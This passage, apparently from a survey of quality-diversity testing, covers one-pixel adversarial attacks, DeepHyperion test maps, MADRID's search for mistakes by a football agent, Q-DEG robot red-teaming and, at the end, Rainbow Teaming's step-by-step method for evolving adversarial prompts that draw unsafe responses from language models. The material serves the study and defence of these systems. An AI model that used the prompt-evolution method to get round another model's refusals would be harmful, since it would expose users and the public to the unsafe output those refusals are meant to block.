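|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at one of the eight adjacent pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

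The first row is a share of all images, and the other two are shares of the successful attacks. The attacks still worked about a third of the time when the change was moved by one pixel, seven to ten times as often as when it was moved to a random place.

Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable unit is the receptive field, the patch of the image that feeds into a neuron, rather than the pixel or the neuron itself. Adjacent pixels share many of the same patches. With 3-by-3 filters, each pixel lies in nine patches and shares six of them with the pixel beside it and four with the one diagonally next to it. They also thought the similar rates for two very different networks supported this account.

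The test establishes that vulnerable pixels cluster. It is weaker evidence that receptive fields cause the clustering, because neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar colours and lie on the same object, and the experiment did not vary the size of the patches. A neighbour where the borrowed colour failed may still be vulnerable to a different colour.

### Searching for many pixels at once

If vulnerable pixels come in clusters, an analyst would want a map of all of them. The original attack is poorly suited to making one because its population converges on one or two pixels. In *Revealing vulnerable regions through diverse adversarial examples*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined the results of ten runs on each image and still found an average of only 1.3 to 2.7 different pixels per vulnerable image.

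Their own method, VrdAttack, keeps differential evolution but adds fitness sharing, a technique from 1987 that makes candidates in a crowded area divide their fitness between them. The raw fitness Fᵢ of a candidate is 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct class. The search ranks candidates by a reduced score:

> F′ᵢ = Fᵢ / Σⱼ sh(dᵢⱼ)
>
> sh(d) = 1 − d/σ if d < σ, and 0 otherwise

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between two candidates' pixels and σ is the sharing radius. The general formula raises d/σ to a power, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The sum includes the candidate itself, at distance 0, so a candidate with no neighbours keeps its full fitness.

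Suppose σ is 4 pixels, and a candidate with a raw fitness of 0.90 has neighbours 1 and 2 pixels away. The sum is 1 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 2.25, so its shared fitness is 0.90 / 2.25 = 0.40. It now ranks below a lone candidate in a corner with a raw fitness of 0.50.

The algorithm now pools 200 parents with 200 children and removes the half with the lowest shared fitness, instead of having children compete with their own parents. It always keeps the candidate with the highest raw fitness. After 100 generations, it tries each surviving pixel change on the image separately and discards those that fail to change the label. The rest form a heat map, in which a brighter pixel means a larger fall in confidence. Dong and colleagues cite the method as an example of search that preserves diversity (Xin Yao is an author of both papers).

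The penalty discourages crowding but doesn't prevent it, because the method, unlike MAP-Elites, has no archive that reserves a cell for each part of the image. The map can contain at most 200 pixels because that is the size of the population.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues also went through the image pixel by pixel, running a tiny differential evolution on the colour alone, with ten candidates and four generations at each position. This took 40,960 queries per image, about twice as many as VrdAttack. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

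| | ResNet18 | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Images with a vulnerable pixel** | | | |
| VrdAttack | 28.4% | 32.6% | 60.2% |
| Ten runs of the one-pixel attack | 27.2% | 32.0% | 58.4% |
| Pixel by pixel | 28.5% | 32.1% | 60.0% |
| **Vulnerable pixels per such image** | | | |
| VrdAttack | 37.3 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Ten runs of the one-pixel attack | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Pixel by pixel | 23.3 | 31.9 | 30.6 |

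VrdAttack was also about nine times faster than the ten runs. Every pixel it reports is a confirmed failure, because the network misclassified the image when that pixel was changed. Pixels it leaves out may still be vulnerable. The pixel-by-pixel check visited every position and still found fewer, so 40 queries are too few to show that a pixel is safe. Ruling out every colour would take exact verification instead of search. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many pixels both methods found, which would have helped estimate how many both missed.

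On ImageNet, VrdAttack used 800 candidates and found a vulnerable pixel in 11.7% of images for AlexNet and 10.7% for ResNet50. The average map held 28.5 pixels for AlexNet and 21.6 for ResNet50, out of 50,176 in each image.

### Pixels in the background

Zhao and colleagues examined whether the vulnerable pixels lay on the object or in the background. They separated object from background in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a segmentation program with some manual help. Of the images with any vulnerable pixel, 61% to 67% had at least one in the background, depending on the network, and the background held 29% to 40% of all vulnerable pixels. Changing one of these lowered the confidence in the right answer by an average of 54.6 percentage points.

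Wang and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the foreground is far more vulnerable. They restricted the one-pixel search to either the foreground or the background. For VGG16, the attack succeeded on 43.4% of images when it could change any pixel, 41.6% when restricted to the foreground and 18.2% when restricted to the background. The pattern was similar for the other networks and for ImageNet.

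The two sets of results are closer than they appear. Dividing Wang and colleagues' background rates by their whole-image rates gives 42% to 48%, so changing a background pixel was enough in nearly half of the cases where changing any pixel was. The remaining gap could come from the search, since fitness sharing pushes candidates out of the crowded centre and into the background. Neither result shows that a background pixel is as likely to be vulnerable as one on the object. Comparing the two likelihoods from Zhao and colleagues' percentages would require knowing how much of each image is background, which they do not report.

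The background mattered most for planes, birds and ships. Changing a pixel behind a ship often made the network classify the image as a plane, while the reverse was rarer. Zhao and colleagues connect this with the training photographs. In samples of 100 images per class, 60 of the ship images contained sky, but only 7 of the plane images contained sea. According to them, the network has learned to treat sky as evidence of a plane, much as the app in the earlier example treats pale ground as evidence of a wolf. For cats and dogs, which have no such typical background, the vulnerable pixels were mostly on the animal.

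This hypothesis about a weakness is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. A single odd pixel stands out more against plain sky than against fur, and that contrast might be enough to disturb the network. Replacing the sky behind the same ship and repeating the search would help separate the two explanations.

The vulnerable pixels often lay outside the areas that standard explanation methods such as Grad-CAM highlight. Zhao and colleagues take this as a challenge to those methods, although they compare the maps only on selected examples. The two kinds of map also show different things, since Grad-CAM highlights the parts of the image that support the model's current answer, while an attack finds places where a change can overturn it.

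### Image, model or search settings?

Retraining gives the clearest evidence that the region depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues retrained the same ResNet18 design using adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small harmful changes spread over all the pixels, and tested it on the same 1,000 images. The share of images with a vulnerable pixel fell from 28.4% to 14.0% with one version of this training, PGD, and to 9.7% with another, TRADES. The share of vulnerable pixels in the background rose from 29% to 49% with PGD and 54% with TRADES.

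The successful changes that remained under TRADES were much weaker. Those to the foreground lowered confidence in the right answer by only 5.0 points on average, compared with 74.1 for the ordinary network. A drop that small can change the label only if the top two classes were already nearly tied.

The three networks also had different vulnerable regions. The vulnerable pixels of any two networks overlapped by 5% to 8%, and only 1.2% were common to all three. Two random sets of about 40 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image would overlap by about 2%, if overlap means the shared pixels as a fraction of all those in either set. So the networks' vulnerable pixels overlap slightly more than chance would predict.

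Whether an image has any vulnerable pixel also depends heavily on the network. ResNet18 and VGG16 were both vulnerable on 16.5% of the images, and VGG16 and NiN on 19.3%. The success rates above would predict about 17% and 20% if the networks' vulnerabilities were independent. The overlap was larger than predicted for ResNet18 and NiN (14.0% of images against 9%) and for all three networks (9.8% against 6%). Some images therefore seem to be easy targets for several networks, perhaps because they are poor examples of their class.

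The one-pixel attack's success rate can differ between two copies of the same architecture, even when their accuracy is similar. The attack succeeded on 43.4% of images against Wang and colleagues' copy of VGG16, which had an accuracy of 85.65%, and on 58.4% against Zhao and colleagues' copy, which had an accuracy of 86.04%. Part of the difference may come from the image samples and from Zhao and colleagues' use of ten runs instead of one.

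The search settings have little effect on whether an image counts as vulnerable, since three quite different procedures agreed to within two percentage points on every network. But they greatly affect the size of the region, which for ResNet18 was 1.3, 23.3 or 37.3 pixels, depending on the procedure. Zhao and colleagues chose the sharing radius, 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for ImageNet, because it produced the largest regions among the values they tried. Allowing a larger change also enlarges the region. When the search could change a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, the success rate on ResNet18 rose from 28.4% to 51.2%, and the patches covered an average of 106 pixels.

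Whether a pixel is vulnerable therefore depends on the image and the trained network, but the mapped outline of a vulnerable region also depends partly on the search. It is unclear how much the search matters, because there is no baseline for judging the low overlap between networks. Zhao and colleagues averaged their results over three independent experiments but did not report how closely maps from repeated searches of the same network agreed. If two such maps shared only half of their pixels, some of the apparent disagreement between networks would come from incomplete searches.

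## Maps of test inputs for digit recognition and driving software

A map of vulnerable pixels describes only one photograph, but developers usually want to know which kinds of input a system handles badly, such as thin handwriting or roads with tight bends. In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) used MAP-Elites to sort generated tests by properties like these. They say nobody had tested deep-learning systems this way before.

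The tool was tested on two systems. One is a convolutional network that reads MNIST digits with 99.8% accuracy. The other is a simulated car whose network turns camera images into steering angles. The car has to stay in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road on a clear day.

### How people chose the axes

Three of the researchers looked at 30 digit images, with two people assigned to each. They named the properties that seemed to distinguish the digits and rated each property on a five-point scale. They then met to settle any ratings that differed by more than one point, and someone first suggested tilt as a property at this meeting. Afterward, they split another 600 images among themselves. Four researchers did the same with 40 random roads and then 400 more.

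People can't rate every new candidate during the search, so each property also needed a formula. The team tried several for each property and kept the one that correlated best with the ratings.

| Property | Measurement | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Digit: boldness | number of light pixels | 0.67 |
| Digit: discontinuity | total distance between consecutive sections | 0.90 |
| Digit: tilt | slope of a line fitted to the non-black pixels | 0.43 |
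| Digit: smoothness | average angle of the curves | 0.05 |
| Road: smoothness | radius of the tightest turn | 0.58 |
| Road: complexity | number of turns of more than 5° | 0.63 |
| Road: orientation | number of 10° compass sectors covered | 0.66 |

They dropped smoothness for digits, which the raters had also disagreed on. The formula for tilt is fairly weak too. Its correlation of 0.43 with the ratings means that it accounts for only about 18% of their variation, so a cell for left-leaning digits may contain some that look upright to a person.

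For the car, the team added two descriptors of behaviour from earlier work on driving quality: how much the steering angle varies and the car's average distance from the centre of its lane.

### Mutating strokes and roads instead of pixels

DeepHyperion mutates a simplified model of the input and turns the result back into an image or a road. For a digit, a tracing program converts the image into Bézier curves, which are smooth segments shaped by a few control points. DeepHyperion moves these points slightly and redraws the digit as a 28-by-28 image. A mutated 5 might have a longer tail, but it should still look like handwriting.

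A road starts as ten control points, each 25 metres from the last, with a smooth curve through them. A mutation moves a point, which bends the road. If the new road crosses itself or leaves a fixed square, the program tries another mutation.

This keeps the search among plausible inputs, but someone has to build a suitable model for each type of input. Random mutation can also waste many attempts, so *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses explanation techniques to guide the mutations.

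The search also needs to know how close each system is to failing. Zohdinasab and colleagues define a margin m for each, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

> digit: m = p(correct digit) − highest p(any other digit)
>
> road: m = smallest value of (w/2 − d) during the drive

Here w is the width of the lane and d is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the middle of the lane. A negative margin is a failure. If the classifier sees an image of a 5 and gives "5" a probability of 0.60 and "6", its next choice, 0.30, the margin is 0.30. If these probabilities change to 0.40 and 0.45, the margin is −0.05. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that drifts at most 1.5 metres from the middle has a margin of 0.5 metres, and one that drifts 2.3 metres has a margin of −0.3 metres. Since only the centre of mass counts, the car can have two wheels over the line and still pass.

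### How many failing cells it found

The team compared DeepHyperion with two earlier test generators, giving each the same running time. DeepJanus uses the same stroke and road models but looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. DLFuzz perturbs the pixels of single images, so it can't test roads. All the digit tests started from images of a 5. The final maps had up to 25 cells along each axis.

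| Average per run | Digit classifier | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Number of runs | 30 | 10 |
| DeepHyperion, failing cells | over 100 on every map | at least 10.5 on every map |
| DeepHyperion, failing inputs | 1,163 to 7,292 | 140 to 213 |
| DeepJanus, failing inputs | 43 | 5 |
| DLFuzz, failing inputs | 111 | – |

The digit maps used the three possible pairs of boldness, discontinuity and tilt, and the car maps used five pairs. Pairing the two behaviour descriptors for the car gave the most striking result, with an average of 53.4 failing cells, 48.3 more than DeepJanus found.

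These figures overstate DeepHyperion's advantage, because DeepJanus returns only a final selection and discards other failures it finds during the search. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (2023), this time counting the discarded inputs. DeepHyperion still found significantly more failing cells than DeepJanus and DLFuzz on all three digit maps. On roads, however, DeepJanus matched even an improved version of DeepHyperion on two of the three maps. AsFault, which evolves dangerous roads with an ordinary genetic algorithm, found almost no failures, though it may be better suited to higher speeds and longer roads.

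So the search's advantage on roads is more in how much of the map it fills than in how many kinds of failure it finds. Neither study tried random mutation of the same strokes and roads, which would have shown how much the result depends on selection.

The improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, prefers parents whose offspring have often entered the map. If the search has picked a parent four times and one of its offspring entered the map, the parent's score is 1/4. The search favours high-scoring parents half the time and otherwise picks an elite at random. It also stops rewarding a lower margin once the margin reaches −0.1, since a different failure is more useful than a more extreme version of a known one. DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failing cells than the original on five of the six maps.

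### From a failing area to a hypothesis

A developer reading a map needs to know how often a cell's inputs fail, as well as whether its elite does, so DeepHyperion also records the failure rate among all the inputs generated for each cell. It highlights a cell if this rate is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. At the usual 95% confidence level, five failures out of five are not enough (the lower end is 0.57), but eight out of eight are (0.68).

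On the map of tilt against boldness, the highlighted area contains thin, left-leaning 5s. A developer might guess that the classifier relies on thick or upright strokes, and could check this by thickening the same digits without changing their shape. On the map of discontinuity against boldness, the stored images suggest that the classifier also misreads some bold 5s when part of the stroke closes into a circle, which makes them look like a 6 or a 9.

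The road maps are harder to interpret. Zohdinasab and colleagues found a clear failing area on the map that combined the tightest turn with the car's average distance from the centre of the lane. They concluded that roads with at least one very sharp turn are likely to cause a failure if they also make the car drive close to the edge. The second part of this explanation is partly circular, because a failure is defined as a large distance from the centre. The map that combined two features of road shape, the number of turns and the tightest radius, had no area where failure was highly likely. The team took this as a sign that behaviour descriptors, such as distance from the centre, are more useful, but they may seem so only because they measure something so close to the failure itself.

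Measuring turns by their radius may also have hidden a pattern. The 2023 study replaced the radius with its inverse, the curvature, because the radius varied widely among smooth roads that were easy to drive. If 25 cells cover radii from 0 to 250 metres, sharp turns of 5 and 9 metres share a cell, while gentle turns of 150 and 200 metres are five cells apart. If the cells instead cover curvatures from 0 to 0.25, the two sharp turns are about nine cells apart and the two gentle ones share a cell. An example map of curvature and number of turns in the 2023 study shows the car failing on sharp curves however many turns the road has.

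This gives the developer a hypothesis about road shape alone. On the map of steering variation against curvature, DeepHyperion-CS found an average of 12.1 failing cells where the training roads had not already exposed a failure, and none of those cells contained a training road. The car may fail there because it was trained on too few similar roads. Straightening the sharpest bend of a failing road would test whether the bend causes the failure, and retraining the car on similar roads would test whether the lack of training data explains it. The study counted the gaps in the training data but did not retrain the car to see whether filling them helped.

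A high failure share also doesn't mean that most real inputs with those properties would fail. The search keeps mutating inputs that fail or nearly fail, so many inputs in a cell may be close variants of each other with the same defect. That makes the confidence interval too narrow, because it is calculated as if the inputs were independent. On the map of lane position against number of turns, nearly half of the newly found failing cells (9.5 of 20.7) also contained training roads, and the car had driven all of those correctly. Something other than the two descriptors must separate the correct drives from the failures in these cells.

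### Are the failures real?

As with the GAN's digits, some of the generated 5s may have turned into another digit that the classifier reads correctly. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied how often this happens by asking 220 people to judge images from five test generators. The study counted an image as valid if people could recognise it as one of the possible classes, and then checked whether it still belonged to its original class. Two people judged each image, and the study excluded it if they disagreed about its validity.

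The five included DeepJanus, which uses the same model of a digit as DeepHyperion, but not DeepHyperion itself. Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on MNIST and on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. All the images started as a 5, and the classifier had misread every final version.

| DeepJanus, 100 images per dataset | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges agreed | 96 | 76 |
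| Valid, out of those | 100% | 61% |
| Still a 5, out of the valid ones | 93% | 9% |
| Confirmed failures (calculated) | about 89 | about 4 |

The stroke model therefore works well for the simple digits it was designed for but very badly for house numbers, where it produced black-and-white outlines that looked nothing like the original photographs. A model of the input doesn't guarantee valid tests unless it suits the data.

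The MNIST result is reassuring for DeepHyperion but not conclusive, because DeepJanus searches for inputs near the point where the classifier changes its answer, while DeepHyperion also searches for inputs in distant cells and can repeatedly mutate descendants of the same digit. The 2021 version set no limit on how far a digit could move from the original. DeepHyperion-CS added one, rejecting a digit if its pixels differ too much from those of its starting image. The bold 5s that close into a circle are the obvious cases to show to people, since the researchers' description suggests that some could pass for another digit.

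Software can't replace the human judges yet. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, which reject images that look too different from the training data. The validators accepted at most 1% of DeepJanus's house numbers, although human judges recognised most of the ones they agreed on with each other. The validators also don't check whether the label has changed, which is why *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human participants instead.

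Test roads, unlike digit images, have no labels that changes could make wrong, but a failure can come from the simulator instead of the driving software. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) ran DeepHyperion's search separately in two simulators to produce maps that could be compared. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran every candidate in several simulators during the search and counted a failure as valid only if it also occurred in the other simulators. Across three lane-keeping systems, an average of 47% of the failures found with a single simulator were valid, compared with 65% when they merged the results of separate searches and 70% when they used the simulators together during the search.

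This result gives serious reason to doubt the failures in the 2021 road maps, which came from a single simulator. It doesn't mean that half of them were false, because Sorokin and colleagues tested different driving systems with a different search. Agreement between simulators is also only a proxy for a test on a real road, since simulators can share an error, and the one that disagrees may be the most realistic.

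The pass criterion can also be wrong. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, give the example of a simulated car that runs a red light but passes because it stays in its lane. They showed 50 people simulated drives, mostly in virtual reality, and found that judgements of safety varied with the scene's complexity and whether the person could control the car's speed. DeepHyperion's empty roads avoid most of these complications, but a passing cell on its maps shows only that the car kept to its lane.

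### Axes without human raters

Measurable properties are hard to list for photographs of pizza or teddy bears, and a model with control points is even harder to build. *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2026) automates both steps in a tool called DeepTheia. The tool feeds each image to a neural network and takes the long list of numbers that the network computes internally. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then reduces the list to the two combinations that vary most, which become the map's axes. For photographs, an image generator produces the mutations.

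To compare these axes with the human ones, they measured how mixed each cell is. If p is the share of its inputs that fail, its impurity is:

> impurity = 1 − (p² + (1 − p)²)

A cell where nine out of ten inputs fail has an impurity of 0.18, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.5. On digits, the human-chosen axes gave averages of 0.031 to 0.083. The automatic axes gave 0.028 when DeepTheia took its numbers from the classifier under test and 0.052 when it used a separate network, VGG16. On photographs the averages were 0.011 to 0.061. (About 40% of the photograph cells held a single image, which always has an impurity of 0. Leaving these out would raise the averages by about two thirds, which is still low.)

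The automatic axes therefore separate failures from successes about as well as the human ones, but they have no names. To test whether people could make sense of the cells, participants were shown four images from one cell beside four from different cells. They picked the same-cell images as the more similar group 78% of the time, so a developer can often see that the failures in a cell belong together but still has to work out what they share. De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025) address the same problem with TopoMap, which groups failures by building a map of input features, without access to the model's internals. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) uses no predefined map and instead makes diversity one of the goals of the search.

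The failures DeepTheia found were also useful for retraining. After the digit classifier trained on half of them, its accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to more than 99%, with no loss on ordinary test images. For photographs, accuracy on the unseen failures rose to between 51% and 63%, while ordinary accuracy fell from about 79% to 77%. These gains depend on the labels being right, but participants in the human study judged only similarity. If a 5 had turned into a 6 and the retrained classifier had learned to call it a 5, that would have counted as an improvement.

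## Game positions that expose a football-playing agent

DeepHyperion's margin registers a failure whenever the simulated car leaves its lane, even if no driver could have taken the bend. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, addressed this problem by putting a second player in the same situation and comparing the results. Their method, MADRID, uses MAP-Elites to find starting positions in simulated 11-a-side football from which a strong trained team makes strategic mistakes.

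In *TiZero*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) had trained that team over 45 days by having it play against earlier copies of itself, without any human examples. A single neural network controls all ten outfield players, and simple built-in rules control the goalkeeper. In their tests, TiZero won 85% of its matches and lost 6.5%. Its skill rating was 45.2, compared with 37.2 for the best earlier system and 24.9 for the hardest opponent supplied with the game.

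### Evolving a starting position

Each candidate is a list of 42 numbers, the x and y coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The search begins with random placements, and a mutation shifts everyone a little. The game then runs from that position for at most 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match, and stops early if either side scores. (The published pseudocode is plain MAP-Elites with random shifts. The experiments used a variant, CMA-ME, that adapts its mutations to the ones that have recently improved the archive.)

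The ball's position provides two descriptors, which divide the pitch into 160 cells. The archive's third dimension is the reference policy, the other player that the search measures TiZero against. A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its actions. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies: 48 checkpoints, which are copies of TiZero saved at different points in its training, and the game's easy, medium and hard bots.

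That makes 8,160 cells. A mutated position keeps its parent's reference policy, so the archive is in effect 51 separate maps of the pitch, one for each reference policy. A position that works well with one policy never spreads to another policy's map.

### Regret as fitness

The fitness of a position is TiZero's regret, which is the reference policy's return minus TiZero's own return from the same position:

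> regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is the return of team A when it plays team B. It is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if time runs out without a goal. TiZero controls the opposing team in both matches, so the matches differ only in who controls the first team. The game has random elements, so the search averages the regret over four repeats.

Suppose the reference policy scores in three of four matches and the fourth is goalless, for a return of 0.75. TiZero then takes over the same team and scores in one match, while the other three are goalless, for a return of 0.25. The regret is the difference, 0.50.

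Strictly, regret compares a policy with the best possible one, but nobody knows how to play perfect football, so the reference policy stands in for it. This table compares the two versions, again with invented numbers:

| Position | Reference return | TiZero return | Best possible return | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero often wastes a chance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
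| Anyone would score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anyone would concede | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both policies waste a chance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows the hopeless position. A search that rewarded goals against TiZero would give this position the highest possible score, and could fill the archive with positions where an attacker stands in front of an empty net. Its regret is zero because a different policy would have done no better. Samvelyan (2024) makes the same argument about training in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on MADRID. Regret is low for tasks that are too easy and for tasks that nobody can solve.

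A regret of 1 can arise in two ways. The reference policy may score where TiZero doesn't, or TiZero may concede where the reference policy doesn't. The number also doesn't identify which TiZero team made the mistake, so someone has to watch the matches to find out. If the reference policy scores, the attacking TiZero may have missed a chance in its own match, or the defending TiZero may have defended badly against the reference policy.

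### What the search found

The team ran MADRID for 5,000 iterations, with three random seeds for each reference policy. Each run took about eight and a half days. They compared it with two simpler baselines, "targeted" and "random". The targeted baseline kept the archive but filled it with new random positions instead of mutating the ones it had already found. The random baseline had no archive.

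The targeted baseline almost matched MADRID early on and then fell behind. The two methods differ only in whether they build on earlier finds, so this comparison is more useful than the one with the random baseline, and it provides the evidence for selection and mutation that the road and digit studies lacked. The random baseline's average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero generally played random positions a little better than the reference policies did. Unusual starting arrangements of players therefore don't fully explain TiZero's mistakes in MADRID's positions.

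In around 90% of the positions MADRID produced, a nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the remaining matches were goalless. Samvelyan attributes the goalless matches to the randomness of the game. Some could also come from positions where the reference policy did better by not conceding.

Each regret estimate comes from only four repeats, and the archive keeps the highest score in each cell, so it favours positions whose scores were raised by chance. If two equally good policies each score in half of their matches and the rest are goalless, there is a 3.5% chance that four repeats will show a regret of 0.75 or more. Over thousands of iterations, some positions will get high scores this way. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report replaying the stored positions to obtain fresh scores, so the final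 regret values are probably somewhat too high. The thesis warns more generally that errors in estimating regret can lead a search towards failures caused by chance.

As expected, later checkpoints exposed more severe mistakes than earlier ones, because a stronger reference policy comes closer to the best possible return. The three bots did about as well as checkpoints from the middle of training.

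The paper's map for one checkpoint, TiZero-048, was sparse at first, with low regret. By the end, positions with high regret covered the whole pitch, and neighbouring cells mostly had similar values. Regret tended to be higher where the ball was close to the goal that the reference policy was attacking. The scoring rule may partly explain this, since a bad pass in midfield rarely leads to a goal within 13 seconds.

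One cell stood out with a regret of 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. With four repeats, this means that in seven of the eight matches from this position, either the reference policy scored or TiZero conceded, and the other match was goalless.

### Naming the mistakes from replays

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers took the highest-ranking positions across all reference policies and watched the matches. For most of the mistakes they show the starting position, what TiZero did and what the reference policy did instead. They named eleven:

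| Mistake | TiZero | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offside pass | passes to a teammate who is clearly offside | keeps the ball, runs at goal and scores |
| Own goal | shoots into its own net | counterattacks and often scores |
| Slow opponent | three defenders fail to stop a slow attacker | controls that attacker, who walks past them and scores |
| Narrow angle | shoots from the side and the goalkeeper blocks it | moves to a better position and scores |
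| No pass | shoots and the goalkeeper blocks it | passes to a better-placed teammate, who scores |
| Shot at a sprint | shoots while sprinting and the goalkeeper blocks it | stops sprinting and scores |
| Aimless running | runs up and down in the same area with the ball | attacks the goal |
| Poor defending | takes a bad line and leaves room for a shot | closes the attacker down |
| Retreating team | runs back, leaving one attacker without support | moves the attacker to a better position and scores |
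| Hesitation | waits until the goalkeeper takes the ball | shoots at once and scores |
| Missed chance | runs away from a ball it could have reached | reaches the ball before the goalkeeper and scores |

The comparison makes these replays much easier to interpret than a failure alone. A blocked shot might be bad luck, but if another policy scores from the same position by passing first, the viewer can examine the agent's decision to shoot instead of pass.

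The eleven names reflect the researchers' own interpretation of selected matches. The researchers don't report how many positions fell under each name, or whether other viewers would have sorted the replays the same way. The archive can't settle how to sort them, because an offside pass and a shot from a narrow angle can begin in the same cell.

Some of the mistakes may belong to one attack family. Samvelyan and colleagues observed that TiZero's players sprint all the time, and they link this to both the failed shots and the trouble with slow opponents. If constant sprinting is the underlying weakness, changing it should help with both. TiZero's software already blocks actions that make no sense in a given situation, so researchers could block sprinting just before a shot, replay the same positions and see whether TiZero scores more often.

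The offside passes need a similar test. The paper concludes that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rules. Lin and colleagues had included markers for potentially offside teammates in the network's input, so TiZero had the information but failed to act on it in these positions. The replays don't show whether it ignores the markers in general or only when the players are arranged in ways it rarely encountered in training.

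### Mistakes that the reference policies share

The last row of the regret table shows a kind of mistake that MADRID can't detect. If TiZero and every reference policy waste the same chance, the estimated regret is zero, just as it would be if TiZero had played perfectly. More iterations would not help, because the mistake doesn't affect the fitness. The estimate is therefore only a lower bound on the true regret, even before allowing for luck.

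This is a practical concern because 48 of the 51 reference policies are checkpoints from the same training run as TiZero. They had the same inputs and rewards, and they learned by playing one another. If none of them ever exploited a certain mistake, training would have done little to correct it in TiZero, and the checkpoints may all make it too.

The bots provide some evidence that it helps to use reference policies with a different history from TiZero's. All three bots regularly passed to better-placed teammates, which exposed TiZero's reluctance to do so. The most common mistake they revealed was hesitation before shooting. Even the hardest bot is far weaker than TiZero overall, but a reference policy only has to be better in the position at hand. A sensible next step would be to add other programs with a different history, such as TiKick, the previous best system, which learned from recorded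 matches of another program.

Samvelyan's thesis describes the results as "surprising blind spots in otherwise competent agents" and argues that such testing should be a core part of development rather than a final check. It also names MADRID as the direct inspiration for Rainbow Teaming, which applies the same kind of search to prompts for language models. The team left retraining TiZero on these positions to future work.

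A more recent search for robot failures includes retraining and uses no reference policies. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their method, Q-DEG, varies the objects' positions, the lighting, the colours and the camera angle, and runs the model four times in each scene. The fitness is the share of runs that fail, but a scene where all four fail scores zero, because at least one success is needed to show that the task is possible.

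Some such rule was necessary because, when the team drew scenes at random from the full range of settings, the models failed so consistently that few scenes produced a mix of successes and failures. Out of 800 scenes per model, the average number with mixed results was 0, 29 and 179 for the three models. But the rule also discards any mistake that the model makes every time. TiZero never scored from the position with a regret of 1.75, so if success meant scoring, Q-DEG's rule would have given MADRID's most striking find a fitness of zero.

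The team then trained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes. The success rate of one model, π0.5, rose from 38% to 82% in Q-DEG scenes held out of training and fell from 98% to 96% on the ordinary tasks. Another model, π0-FAST, improved only from 55% to 56% in the held-out scenes and fell from 97% to 90% on the ordinary tasks.

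## Evolving prompts sorted by risk and style

A language model may refuse a plainly worded harmful request but answer a rephrased version. To find out which requests and phrasings a model fails to refuse, *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) adapted MAP-Elites to prompts. Its archive has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, along one axis and ten attack styles, such as role play and slang, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one adversarial prompt, which the search optimizes to make the model's response as unsafe as possible.

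### Rewriting a prompt towards a chosen cell

Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before changing a candidate, whereas standard MAP-Elites changes a candidate at random and then checks which cell it falls in. One iteration of Rainbow Teaming runs as follows.

1. **Parent.** The program picks a stored prompt at random.
2. **Destination.** It picks a different cell, favouring those with weak elites.
3. **Rewriting.** A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new style.
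4. **Filter.** The program discards the result if it shares too much wording with the parent. This removes about 24% of the rewrites.
5. **Response.** The target model answers the new prompt.
6. **Comparison.** Another language model, the judge, reads this response beside the response to the cell's elite and decides which is more unsafe. It votes several times, with the order swapped, because such judges can favour whichever response comes first. The winner keeps the cell.

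In step 2, the probability of picking a cell is proportional to e^(−F/t). F is the probability, according to a safety classifier called Llama Guard, that the response to the cell's elite is unsafe, and t is 0.1. A cell with F = 0.2 is therefore e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely to be picked as one with F = 0.9. (The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, but the comment beside it and the main text both describe a bias towards low fitness.)

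Choosing the cell in advance keeps the mutator from skipping whole categories and removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts. But a cell's label then describes what the mutator was instructed to write, which may differ from what it wrote. If the mutator writes a formal sentence when instructed to use slang, the sentence still competes for the slang cell.

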